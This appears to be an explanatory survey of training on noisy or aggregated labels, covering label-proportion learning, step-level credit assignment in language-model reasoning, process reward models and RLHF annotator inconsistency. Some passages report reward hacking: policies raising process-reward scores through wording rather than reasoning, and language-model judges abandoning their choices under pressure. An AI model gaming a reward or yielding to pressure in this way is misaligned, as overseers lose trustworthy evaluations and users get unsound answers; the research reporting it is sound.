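*Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) introduces a large open data set from Taobao for predicting sales that are not later refunded, along with a method called TESLA. A system that only adds positive labels cannot correct a label when a sale is refunded, so TESLA predicts conversions and refunds in separate stages and corrects the bias of each.

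## One label for many cases or many steps

The methods for delayed feedback assume that the platform can match each purchase to the click that led to it. Some reports give only a total. They might show that 30 of last week's 1,000 clicks led to a purchase, but not which 30. Researchers call such a group of cases a "bag" and use the term "learning from label proportions" for training on bags. The model still has to predict the outcome of single clicks.

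Detail also goes missing when a system takes many steps and receives a single score at the end. For example, a language model writes a ten-step solution, and a verifier checks only the final answer. A score of zero shows that something went wrong, but not where or how many mistakes there were. The mathematics also differs from that of clicks, which are separate events whose true labels add up to the total, because the steps of a solution build on one another and their score is not a sum.

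### Where totals come from

Elections are the standard example of one label for many cases, because ballots are secret but officials publish the count for each district. In fertility treatment, a clinic may transfer several embryos and learn only how many implanted.

The recent interest comes mainly from advertising. People click on an advertisement on a publisher's site and buy on the advertiser's, so linking a click to a purchase means following a person from one site to the other. Third-party cookies used to make this easy. In *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions*, Applebaum, Dick and colleagues (2025) explain that Safari and Firefox have dropped such cookies and introduced interfaces that report purchases only in aggregate. One total may cover a whole campaign, so the bags can be very large. In *Easy Learning from Label Proportions*, Busa-Fekete, Choi and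 colleagues (2023) also mention Apple's SKAN, which reports purchases over several displays of an advertisement at once, and a similar interface that Google proposed for Chrome and Android.

Google has since given up on its version. Its *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* retires both Attribution Reporting and Private Aggregation, citing low adoption. PPC Land's *chrome kills most privacy sandbox technologies after adoption fails* dates the announcement to October 17, 2025. According to a vendor's page, Segwise's *Google Privacy Sandbox Update 2026* (2026), Chrome began phasing the tools out in January 2026, plans to remove them in July, and will keep third-party cookies. The status of Apple's and Mozilla's systems is less clear. Applebaum and colleagues still used both as motivation in a February 2026 revision. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learning from Label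 Proportions via Moment Matching*, still cited Apple's system in October, but a citation doesn't show that a system is in use.

### Bag membership as a noisy label

Suppose a company has two bags of 1,000 customers each. In one, 50% of the customers bought something, and in the other, 10% did. The company knows nothing about individual customers, so it labels everyone in the first bag positive and everyone in the second negative.

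| | Labelled positive (50% bag) | Labelled negative (10% bag) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| Truly negative | 500 | 900 | 1,400 |

The false positive rate a is 500 / 1,400, or 0.36. The false negative rate b is 100 / 600, or 0.17. From the unrounded rates, J is 0.48. These labels are poor, but the company can calculate their error rates from the two totals without knowing any true labels, which is rarely possible with other noisy labels.

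If buyers are similar across the two bags, and so are non-buyers, the noise is class-dependent and the relation between true and observed probability applies. A customer whose true probability of buying is 0.5 has a 0.595 probability of being in the 50% bag, so the company should set its threshold at 0.595 to select customers who are more likely than not to buy. A threshold of 0.5 would select everyone whose true probability is above 0.3, the overall share of buyers.

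For two bags of equal size, the algebra simplifies to

J = (difference between the two shares) / (4 × overall share × (1 − overall share)),

which gives 0.40 / 0.84 = 0.48 here. The signal is proportional to the difference between the bags. If their shares were 32% and 28%, J would be only 0.048, and the company would need about a hundred times as many customers to learn the same thing.

Zhang, Wang and Scott (2022), in *Learning from Label Proportions by Learning with Label Noise*, extend this idea from two classes to any number. With ten classes, their method takes ten bags, numbers them, and uses the number of the bag as the noisy label of every case in it. An entry of the transition matrix is then the probability that a case of true class i is in bag j. By Bayes' rule,

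T(i,j) = (weight of bag j) × (share of class i in bag j) / (overall share of class i).

In the example with two bags, each bag has a weight of 0.5, so the chance that a buyer is in the 10% bag is 0.5 × 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.17, as before. The weighted average of the bags' class shares must equal the overall class shares. With two classes, the bags must have different shares, and the overall share must lie between them. With more classes, no bag's class mix can be a combination of the others', and the overall mix must lie inside the region that the bags span.

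Most data sets have far more bags than classes. The method sorts the bags at random into groups of ten, calculates a transition matrix for each group, and trains one model on all the groups. It uses forward correction, which passes the model's predictions through the matrix before comparing them with the bag labels. Ten random bags often cannot reproduce the overall mix of classes. One version of the algorithm weights the bags by size and accepts a slightly different overall mix for each group, while another looks for the weights that bring the mix closest to the correct one.

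The experiments compare this with proportion matching, the usual method, which trains a model so that its average prediction over a bag matches the bag's share. The table shows the percentage of test images each method classified correctly, using the closest-weights version.

| Images and network | Bag size | Proportion matching | Proportion matching, regularised | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
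| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 32 | 42.6 | 49.1 | 79.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 256 | 37.5 | 44.2 | 74.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 32 | 78.4 | 79.1 | 65.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 1,024 | 52.0 | 48.8 | 61.7 |
| EMNIST letters, ResNet18 | 32 | 93.2 | 93.1 | 91.5 |
| EMNIST letters, ResNet18 | 2,048 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 86.6 |

The noise method wins most of the full set of comparisons, often by a wide margin, but some of those margins are weak evidence that it is better. Proportion matching reached 78.4% on CIFAR-10 with one network and 42.6% with another, on bags of the same size, so its training probably failed in the second case for reasons unrelated to the labels. The noise method's lower memory use is a firmer advantage. Proportion matching has to process several whole bags at once, and with the largest bags it sometimes exceeded the graphics card's 16 gigabytes.

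The researchers also drew each bag's class mix at random from all possible mixes, so the bags varied widely. Earlier studies had shuffled the data and split it into bags with nearly the same class mix, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes learning much harder.

### A substitute label for random bags

If a browser groups clicks at random, the shares differ only by chance. With an overall rate of 30% and bags of 1,000, two bags typically differ by about two percentage points, which gives a J of about 0.02. Busa-Fekete and colleagues designed a method for such bags, called EasyLLP. For bags of size k, it gives every case in a bag the substitute label

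k × (bag average) − (k − 1) × (overall rate).

The first term is the number of positives in the bag. For any one case in the bag, this number equals, on average, that case's true probability of being positive plus the overall positive rate for each of the other k − 1 cases, because those are a random draw. Subtracting the expected contribution of the other cases leaves the true probability for that case.

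Suppose a bag holds ten clicks, 10% of all clicks convert, and one of the ten has a true conversion probability of 0.60. The other nine produce 0.9 conversions on average, so bags with such a click average 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 conversions. The substitute label subtracts 0.9 from the bag's conversions, so it averages 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6, the correct value for that click. It can still be far off in a single bag. If the bag has three conversions, the label is 3 − 0.9 = 2.1, and training counts each of the ten clicks as 2.1 positives and −1.1 negatives. If the bag has none, the label is −0.9.

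The substitute label is the number of positives minus a constant, so both have the same variance:

k × (overall rate) × (1 − overall rate).

With a rate of 10%, the variance is 0.09 for an individual label, 0.9 for a bag of ten and 90 for a bag of a thousand, giving standard deviations of 0.3, 0.95 and 9.5. All members of a bag also share the same substitute label, so averaging over the bag does not remove the error.

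*Optimistic Rates for Learning from Label Proportions* (2024) points out that EasyLLP's estimate of the loss therefore varies with the bag's share even for the best possible predictor. The table shows this for a classifier whose true error rate is zero, on bags of ten with an overall rate of 10%. The last column uses a later estimator by Applebaum and colleagues.

| Positives in the bag | Share of bags | Substitute label | Estimated error, EasyLLP | Estimated error, later estimator |
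|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | −0.9 | −0.90 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 19% | 1.1 | 0.86 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 6% | 2.1 | 1.14 | −0.62 |

Both columns average to zero over all bags, as they should, but EasyLLP's estimates are much more scattered. For bags of a thousand, the standard deviation in this example is about 7.6 for EasyLLP's estimate and about 0.25 for the later estimator's. The later estimator starts from 0.18, the error rate of a classifier that marks 10% of cases positive at random. For each bag, it then subtracts twice the product of two deviations: the recorded share minus the overall rate, and the number of predicted positives minus its usual level. These deviations move together when the classifier is good.

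Applebaum and colleagues prove that the variance of their estimator has an upper limit that does not depend on the bag size, k. The number of cases needed for a given accuracy therefore grows in proportion to k, whereas under EasyLLP's guarantee it grows with k². On some simple problems, no method can make it grow more slowly than in proportion to k.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues tested EasyLLP on four two-class tasks, including telling odd digits from even ones and animals from machines. For large bags, the most accurate of the four methods was always EasyLLP or proportion matching. Proportion matching did better when the model was flexible enough for the task. The paper explains this by proving that if the model can represent the true probabilities, matching the shares perfectly on unlimited data recovers them. This guarantee fails when the model is too simple. In one simulation with 100,000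 cases grouped into bags of 500, the proportion-matching loss fell steadily during training while the model's loss on individual cases rose.

Applebaum and colleagues also found that the best method depended on bag size. Proportion matching had the lowest loss for small bags, and their estimator had the lowest for large ones on every task except telling odd digits from even ones. On a stream of advertising data from Criteo, their estimator performed best throughout with bags of 2,048. All these tests used two classes and random bags.

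### Bags formed by region

Zhang and colleagues assume that bags differ only in their proportions of each class, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues assume that bags are drawn at random. Bags formed by region usually satisfy neither condition, because people in different regions differ in income, age and much else, not only in how they vote or what they buy.

Suppose the 50% bag is the north of a country, the 10% bag is the south, and the model's inputs include postcodes. A postcode identifies the bag, so the observed probability is 1 for every northerner, whereas under class-dependent noise it could not exceed 1 − b, or 0.83. The closest fit is a true probability of 1 for everyone in the north and 0 for everyone in the south. That misclassifies 500 northerners and 100 southerners, or 30% of all customers, no better than predicting that nobody buys.

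EasyLLP goes wrong in a different way when each bag of 100 customers comes from a single region. A typical northern bag has 50 buyers, so each customer in it gets a substitute label of 50 − 29.7 = 20.3, while customers in a typical southern bag get −19.7. Random bags also produce large labels, but the errors cancel because the same kind of customer appears in bags with high and low totals. With regional bags, northerners always get labels near 20, so adding more bags doesn't cancel the errors.

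Proportion matching relies on a weaker condition, that each person's outcome depends only on their own features. But it can't recover information that isn't in the totals. For example, with one bag per region, a model can match both totals exactly by predicting 50% for every northerner and 10% for every southerner, without distinguishing between people in the same region.

Ma and colleagues compared these methods on random bags and on clustered bags, which group similar images. They also proposed moment matching, which uses more of the information in each bag's total. If every bag of two has exactly one positive, a model that gives both cases a probability of 0.5 matches the average but implies that a quarter of bags have two positives. Moment matching penalises that discrepancy by comparing pairs and larger sets of labels as well as averages. The image figures below are percentage accuracies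 averaged over bags of 16 to 128.

| Data and bags | Proportion matching | Zhang and colleagues | EasyLLP | Applebaum and colleagues | Moment matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random | 79.7 | 62.6 | 29.4 | 34.9 | 84.2 |
| CIFAR-10, clustered | 86.0 | 50.7 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 87.7 |
| CIFAR-100, random | 52.4 | 52.8 | 1.8 | 7.7 | 55.2 |
| CIFAR-100, clustered | 60.4 | 60.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 61.2 |
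| Blood cells, by patient | 77.4 | 75.1 | 38.0 | 66.3 | 93.9 |

Clustering does not hurt every method. Proportion matching improves on both image sets, probably because bags of similar images have more distinctive label proportions. Clustering breaks the premise of Zhang and colleagues' method, which loses 12 points on CIFAR-10 but gains 8 on CIFAR-100.

EasyLLP falls to chance on clustered bags, but it was already close to chance on random CIFAR-100 bags, where its premise holds. These results therefore show little about how non-random bags affect it. Ma and colleagues attribute the failures to negative losses. When a substitute label is −0.9, a network can drive the loss down without limit by pushing its predicted probability towards zero, so a flexible network may learn to exploit individual bags. An estimator that is correct on average can still be a bad training objective.

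The blood-cell test has the most realistic grouping, since most of its bags correspond to actual patients. Accuracy overstates how well some methods perform on it, because a few of the 13 cell types are much more common than others. On macro-F1, which weights every type equally, moment matching scored 69.8%, proportion matching 29.1% and the method of Zhang and colleagues 26.3%. The researchers used the test data to choose the best version of each model, so all the scores are somewhat optimistic. They also note that cells from one donor may share unobserved influences, which would violate their assumption of independent labels.

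### One score for a chain of steps

Suppose the first five steps of a ten-step solution are right, step six contains a mistake, and the last four build validly on its wrong result. The verifier rejects the answer. If the designer labels every step with the final score, the first five steps become false negatives. Whether the last four labels are also wrong depends on what counts as a correct step. If a valid deduction from a wrong result counts, nine of the ten labels are wrong.

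A right answer can also come from flawed steps. A solution may drop a minus sign at step three and another at step seven, and the two errors cancel. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by striking out the sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4. The verifier accepts both answers, and every step receives a positive label. A policy rewarded for striking out the sixes becomes more likely to strike out the threes in 13/36, which gives the wrong answer, 1/6.

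False negatives become more common as solutions get longer. Suppose each step has a 90% chance of being right if all earlier steps were, and a single mistake always spoils the answer. About 35% of ten-step solutions succeed. Of all the steps taken before any mistake, 41% belong to solutions that fail later, so b is 0.41. It rises to 0.69 with 20 steps and 0.97 with 50. The noise is also case-dependent, because early steps are more likely to be mislabeled. In the ten-step example, a correct first step has a 61% chance of ending up in a failed solution, while a correct tenth step with no mistakes before it is always part of a successful one.

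Whether this biases training depends on the target. In the earlier GRPO example, two of eight responses are right and score +1.73 each, and the six wrong ones score −0.58 each. Suppose four responses begin with the same five correct steps, and two of them finish correctly while two go wrong at step six. The other four start badly and fail. Responses with the correct opening average (2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58) / 4 ≈ +0.58, while those with bad openings average −0.58. Training therefore makes the correct opening more likely, even though half the responses containing it scored negatively.

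Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps in a chain deserve credit for its score. If the target is a correct final answer, one score for the whole chain is a noisy guide to each step but not necessarily a biased one, because with enough samples a step earns credit according to how often it leads to a right answer. That credit can still be wrong, however many samples there are, if the target is valid reasoning. For example, on a multiple-choice question with four options, a policy that completes a sound method only 10% of the time scores higher by guessing, which succeeds 25% of the time.

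GRPO compares each response's reward with the group average. Results collected by Gupta and Joshi show that this underestimates the advantage of responses to hard prompts and overestimates it for easy ones. A group whose responses all have the same reward provides no training signal. If each response has a 5% chance of success, all the responses in a group of eight fail about two-thirds of the time. Giving zero reward to solutions that hit the length limit is another source of error, because it penalises steps that may all be correct. Leaving such solutions out of training helped when the limit was short but not when it was long.

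### Step labels from people and from continuations

A designer who wants to know where a solution went wrong can label its steps separately and train a process reward model, which scores each step. OpenAI's PRM800K data set, released in 2023, contains about 800,000 such labels. People read model-written solutions to mathematics problems and marked steps as good, bad or neutral.

Human labels also contain errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate, from the paper that introduced GRPO, that about 20% of PRM800K's labels are wrong. If those errors were independent and equally likely for good and bad steps, J would be 0.6. For the solution that fails at step six, the chance that the labels correctly pass the first five steps and flag the sixth would be 0.8⁶, or 26%. This is a rough guide, because real errors probably cluster on difficult steps. But an error rate that seems tolerable for single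 steps makes it hard to locate the first mistake in a long solution.

Math-Shepherd, a method from 2023, replaces the human readers with sampling. Unlike a past click, a solution can be rerun from any step, so the method has a language model write several continuations from a given step and checks their final answers. In one version, a step counts as good if any continuation reaches the right answer. In another, its label is the share of continuations that do.

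Both labels measure the chance of success from that point, which is a proxy for whether the step is correct. A model may correct an earlier mistake and succeed, or fail after a correct step because the rest of the problem is too hard. The table applies the any-success rule to an invented example of each case.

| Step | Chance that a continuation succeeds | Labelled good, 8 continuations | Labelled good, 64 continuations |
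|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong step, easy problem | 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| Right step, hard problem | 5% | 34% | 96% |

Extra continuations reduce the false negatives but make the false positives almost certain. Using the share of successes as the label doesn't solve the problem, since the wrong step then gets 0.10 and the right one 0.05. Comparing steps within one solution works better. If 60% of continuations succeed from step five and only 10% from step six, the mistake is very likely at step six. But with eight continuations per step, the standard error of a 60% share is 17 percentage points, so a small drop can't be detected reliably. Even this precision requires 80 continuations for a ten-step solution.

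The labels also depend on which model writes the continuations. A stronger model recovers from more mistakes and solves more hard problems, so the same step can get a different label a few months later, when a stronger model writes the continuations.

### Training on step scores

A process reward model that is fixed before reinforcement learning starts may score the policy's later outputs inaccurately. Gupta and Joshi cite work in which such a model lost accuracy as training went on. In another study, a policy trained with GRPO against a process reward model received steadily higher scores, but 43% of the gain disappeared when the researchers rephrased its responses, so much of the apparent improvement came from wording.

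In a third study, researchers used a process reward model to score whole responses, and the policy's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. Because the scores applied to whole responses, the drop is evidence about errors in the reward model and only weak evidence about whether step-by-step credit works. We also can't tell from these results how much of the damage comes from wrong step labels, because even with perfect labels, a reward model could learn that good steps tend to have a certain style, and a policy could then learn the style without the reasoning.

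## Human judgement in place of the truth

Much of what designers want from an AI system cannot be checked the way a careful reader can check whether a step in a mathematical solution is valid. For example, which of two replies to a worried parent is more helpful is a matter of judgement, so a person reads both and picks one, and that choice becomes the observed label.

A label may be wrong because it is only a proxy, such as a hospital's bills, or because the judge made a mistake that a second reader might catch. It may also record an opinion the judge doesn't have. Someone who has to score the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" from 0 to 100 may have no opinion about it and give a number only because the form requires one. A second reader can't correct that score, because there is no opinion for it to match.

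### Health-care costs in place of medical need

US health systems use commercial software to pick out patients with complex needs for extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one such program in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, with data from its actual use. The article cites industry estimates that tools of this type score about 200 million people a year.

Black patients had considerably more signs of uncontrolled illness than White patients with the same risk score. The program predicted cost, and the health system spends less on Black patients than on White patients because Black patients have less access to care. A Black patient with the same predicted cost as a White patient was therefore likely to be sicker. Removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

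Testing predictions against later bills would not have revealed the problem, because cost looked like a good proxy on some measures of accuracy. The false negative rate was higher for Black patients, so the noise was case-dependent.

Courts and employers have similar gaps in their records. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) list re-arrest as a stand-in for reoffending and supervisors' reviews as a stand-in for job performance. They also point out that a decision can change both the outcome of interest and its stand-in. For example, enrolling a patient in a care programme may improve the patient's health and raise the bills.

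*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) reanalyses the use of cost as a proxy for medical need, treating enrolled and unenrolled patients separately. A false positive here is a patient with high costs but without high medical need.

| Patients | False positive rate | False negative rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
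| Not enrolled | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Enrolled | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The programme's closer supervision probably explains the difference, because it costs money whatever the patient's health. J is almost the same in both groups, but among patients without high need, those enrolled are much more likely to have high recorded costs. Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of high need without the programme and 30% with it. The chance of high recorded costs is 0.37 + 0.24 × 0.60 = 0.51 without the programme and 0.64 + 0.23 × 0.30 = 0.71 with it. A model trained on costs would predict that the programme increases this patient's risk of high need, although it halves that risk.

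Guerdan and colleagues correct for this by using separate error rates for each decision. They also reweight the records, because the patients who received one decision differ from those who received the other. They tested the method on 60,000 simulated cases, predicting outcomes without treatment. A model that ignored both problems was right 47% to 56% of the time, depending on the error rates. Training on true outcomes while ignoring the decision gave about 61%, so accurate labels alone were not enough. The full method reached 73% to 75% when the error rates were known, but only 65% to 69% when it had to estimate them. A model trained on the true outcomes without treatment reached 77%.

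When both error rates were 0.2, a model that accounted for the decision but ignored the label errors did slightly better than the full method. This is consistent with the earlier result that symmetric noise does not move the 0.5 threshold. The method also assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, which is doubtful when the doctor has seen the patient and the model uses only the records.

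### From pairs of replies to a reward model

In RLHF the target is usually something like helpfulness or harmlessness. Annotators typically compare two replies, since people find that easier than giving an absolute score. The Bradley-Terry model turns their choices into rewards. It gives each reply a number r and assumes that

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Replies with equal rewards each win half the time. If A has a reward of 2.0 and B has 0.9, the difference is 1.1 and A should win 75% of the time. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the win rates, because the formula uses only the differences between rewards.

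Training fits the reward model to the annotators' choices. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. If A's reward is 1.1 higher than B's, the loss is 0.29 when an annotator chooses A and 1.39 when an annotator chooses B. Each vote for A pushes the difference up with a strength of 0.25, and each vote for B pushes it down with a strength of 0.75. If A gets 75 votes out of 100, the pushes balance and the difference stays at 1.1. In practice most pairs get a single vote, so the reward model has to pool information from pairs with similar features. As a result, a habit that annotators show across many pairs can end up in the reward.

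The reward difference of 1.1 measures how much better A is only if annotators have stable preferences, those preferences follow quality, and mistakes don't depend on other features of the replies. The vote can't confirm any of this. The reward model would learn the same difference if all 100 annotators leaned towards A but wavered, if 75 firmly preferred A and 25 firmly preferred B, or if 50 preferred A and the other 50 had no opinion and tossed a coin.

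### Answers with no opinion behind them

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many apparently had no view and answered anyway, giving what survey researchers call non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some RLHF annotations are non-attitudes and others are constructed preferences, which people assemble on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, people choose differently when they read of a 90% survival rate than a 10% mortality rate.

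Ghafouri and colleagues examined two datasets of scores on 100-point scales. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies. In *PluriHarms* (2026), annotators in the United States scored how harmful a prompt was, without seeing any reply. When one annotator scored two similar PluriHarms prompts, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 36% of cases. For PRISM, the researchers report 20% in their main results but 55% in an appendix with the same cut-offs, so the real rate is unclear.

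One person scored the greeting quoted above at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls. Of 44 cases in which someone gave identical text scores at least 15 points apart, the researchers classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. That split is weak evidence, because the two categories differ mainly in whether the text gives people a reason to hold an opinion, and the researchers judged that by reading the text.

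Most people were more consistent than these cases suggest. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 71% of scores differed by no more than 15 points and 17% differed by more than 30. Scoring is also a stricter test of consistency than comparison, because someone whose scores change by 20 points from day to day may still choose the same reply every time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better.

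One study measured how inconsistently each annotator scored prompts for harm within a theme, such as privacy, by comparing the spread of their scores on that theme with the spread in random sets of their scores. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority label, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts.

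An appendix describes simulated panels of five annotators. Drawing panels from only the consistent half of annotators, rather than from all of them, changed the labels of 17 prompts, and drawing from only the inconsistent half changed 11. If the 18.6% combines both counts, removing inconsistent annotators alone changed about 11% of labels. Nobody knows which labels were right in either case.

The measure of inconsistency is also open to doubt, because a theme can contain both mild and severe prompts. An annotator who gives 90 to everything about weapons and 30 to everything about money looks consistent. One who gives 10 to a question about the history of gunpowder and 95 to a request for a bomb recipe looks inconsistent, yet a safety team would want that distinction. If such annotators find more of the mild prompts harmless, their averages will be lower, and the 13-point gap could arise without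 any non-attitudes. PluriHarms reports that models fitted to individual annotators predicted scores significantly better than a consensus did, which would be hard to achieve if people were mostly answering at random.

Ghafouri and colleagues also reply to the obvious defences of RLHF. They argue that careless workers do not fully explain the inconsistency, because it persists among people who pass attention checks. They acknowledge that some noise models have separate parameters for each annotator, but argue that these cannot absorb the inconsistency because no parameter can recover an opinion that nobody held. The defence that RLHF already works well enough is harder to dismiss, and they concede that nobody has shown that filtering annotators by consistency produces a better reward model. They estimate that checking consistency by hiding 500 repeated items in a job of 10,000 annotations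 would add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

### Choices that people do not recognise

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators notice when somebody reverses their choices. Psychologists call a failure to notice such a swap "choice blindness". In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, people missed 87% of the swaps. Wu asked 50 online workers to each compare 20 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a data set of human preferences that Anthropic released in 2022. After half the choices, a new page showed the chosen reply and asked for a justification, but four times per person it showed the rejected reply instead. In 91% of these 200 trials, the worker did not object.

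The swaps came after the choice, so they would not have affected the original label. The page also showed only one reply, so workers had to remember which text they had picked. In 35% of the trials, the justification matched the reply they had chosen, even though they raised no objection. In another 36%, it was too vague to match either. Only 21% of the justifications drew on the swapped text, and these are the clearest cases of people defending a choice they had not made. A person can have a real preference between two paragraphs and forget it a minute later. The experiment is therefore better evidence against auditing labels by asking annotators to confirm or explain them than evidence that the labels are wrong.

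Wu ran a similar test on language models that act as judges. Nine of the fifteen models almost always objected when the experimenter calmly claimed they had made the opposite choice. But when the experimenter called the other reply much better and asked them to reconsider, the median model switched its choice 91% of the time. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer judges may behave differently.

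### Firm preferences for the wrong thing

Repeating questions won't reveal that an annotator always takes "helpful" to mean reassuring when the designer means informative, because the annotator's answers will be consistent. Adding annotators who share this reading would only make the reward model predict reassurance more reliably.

Annotators can also agree with the designer about the goal but misjudge how well the system will perform. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. An annotator who expects the car to drive perfectly will prefer the short road. If training on that preference produces a car that sometimes steers badly, the longer road would have been the better choice.

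Suppose arriving by the short road is worth 1, going over the edge is worth −1, and taking the safe road is worth 0. For a perfect driver, the short road is worth 1, so it is better than the safe road. For a car that goes over the edge 60% of the time, the short road is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so the safe road is better. The annotator's label is therefore correct for only one of the two drivers.

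The paper concludes that annotators should not judge as if the system will act perfectly. They should have in mind roughly the best system that training on their comparisons could produce, which few annotators are in a position to know. It also limits the damage from a mistaken belief. If the annotator misjudges the value of one action by δ, and the system discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step, the trained policy loses at most

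δ / (1 − γ).

When δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 10. This is a hundred times the original misjudgement because the policy may repeat the bad action at every step. The proof assumes that the choices contain no errors and that the policy is consistent with all of them.

Dandekar and colleagues found that telling study participants different things about a system's abilities significantly changed their preferences. A company's instructions to its annotators could therefore bias all the labels in the same direction.

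### How often judges disagree

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects rates at which preference labels differ from a reference judgement. The last two rows of the table come from Wu, and the dates are those of the original measurements. MT-Bench is a set of open-ended questions for chatbots.

| Judges and material | Date | Disagreement |
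|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, MT-Bench | 2023 | 19–37% |
| Language models as judges, MT-Bench | 2023 | 15–34% |
| Language models as judges, summaries of Reddit posts | 2024 | 22% |
| Reward models, summaries of Reddit posts | 2023 | 21–27% |
| Reward models, Meta's helpfulness and safety data | 2023 | 36–37% |
| Researchers against annotators, HH-RLHF | 2022 | 37% |
| Online workers against existing labels, HH-RLHF | 2026 | 44% |

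Two people can disagree more often than either of them is wrong. If each independently makes mistakes on 20% of pairs, they will disagree on 2 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 32%. If errors are also independent in HH-RLHF, the 37% disagreement between annotators and researchers implies that each side is wrong about 24% of the time, assuming both are equally accurate. If the researchers are never wrong, the annotators are wrong 37% of the time. Wu puts the noise in the data set at 10% to 15%, but independent errors at that rate on both sides would produce disagreement on only 18% to 26% of pairs.

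All of this assumes that each pair has a right answer. Wu cites *Diverging Preferences*, a 2025 study in which annotators' preferences differed on more than 30% of examples, mostly for systematic reasons. Two people can disagree without either making a mistake if they want different things from a reply.

### Errors that average out and errors that a model learns

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model from survey research to separate the sources of a wrong label:

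observed label = true value + item error + annotator error + situational error.

Item error comes from the item being labelled, such as a blurred photograph that everybody misreads. Annotator error comes from a person's lasting tendencies, such as scoring strictly or misjudging medical claims for lack of training. Situational error varies from one occasion to the next, for example when the same person is tired or distracted.

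Suppose annotator errors on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 10 and situational errors have one of 15. A single score then has a standard deviation of about 18 around the item's usual value. Averaging five scores from one person reduces it to 12, and averaging one score each from five people reduces it to 8. Neither average reduces the item error. Ratings alone can't reveal it, because the item error and the true value are the same for everyone who rates that item. Annotator errors cancel only if people err in different directions, and a confusing instruction page may bias everyone in the same direction.

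For subjective tasks, a second version of the framework gives each annotator a separate true value. Chew and colleagues tested their approach on a data set in which annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another. They found evidence of item, annotator and situational errors, and of a fourth component for the fit between an individual annotator and an item. But neither version has a true value for an annotator who has no opinion, and that annotator's answers would look like large situational errors.

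In pairwise comparisons, situational errors are often close to random flips. If 20% of choices flip at random, a true preference of 75% for A appears in the data as 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 65%, so A still wins, but the reward difference shrinks from 1.10 to 0.62. Wu measured this effect by swapping labels in HH-RLHF and training two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. For the smaller model, the average reward gap between chosen and rejected replies halved when 16% of labels were wrong; for the larger, it halved at 33%. The smaller model's accuracy on unaltered test pairs, the standard measure, fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and 4.5 points with 30%.

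Wu concludes that accuracy doesn't reflect the damage, but accuracy hardly moved partly because random flips shrink the gaps between rewards and mostly preserve their order. Better evidence of harm is that the smaller model changed its preferred reply on 11% of test pairs when 10% of the labels were swapped, although two models trained on identical clean labels would also disagree on some pairs.

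Wu then used the corrupted models to pick the best of up to 64 replies and scored the picks with an uncorrupted model. The benefit of picking shrank as corruption increased and disappeared at 50%. The corrupted models' own scores kept rising with the number of replies, but that isn't evidence of better picks, because the highest of 64 scores will beat the highest of two under any scoring rule.

Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps did far more damage than swapping those on the 30% with the largest. Annotators do waver most on close pairs, but a wavering annotator still labels about half of them correctly, whereas this test makes all of the swapped labels wrong.

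Gao and colleagues provide the strongest support for the view that noisy preferences are good enough. They trained a small language model on preferences with known amounts of error, using a large reward model as the truth. Even with 45% of the labels wrong, the trained model beat its starting point in more than half of comparisons. An extra 10 percentage points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the error rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. They tried three kinds of error: flips at a fixed rate, flips that are more likely when two replies are close in quality, and random errors in each reply's score. None of the three favoured any surface feature of a reply, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when annotators do.

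Designers can neutralise the effect of position on annotators' choices. In an old experiment that Wu describes, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one, though none of them mentioned position. Suppose an annotator wrongly picks the right-hand reply 30% of the time when the left one is better, and wrongly picks the left-hand reply 10% of the time when the right one is better. With "right-hand reply is better" as the positive class, this is class-dependent noise with a = 0.30 and b = 0.10. If the designer shuffles the positions at random, the better reply loses 20% of the time on average, and the bias becomes symmetric noise.

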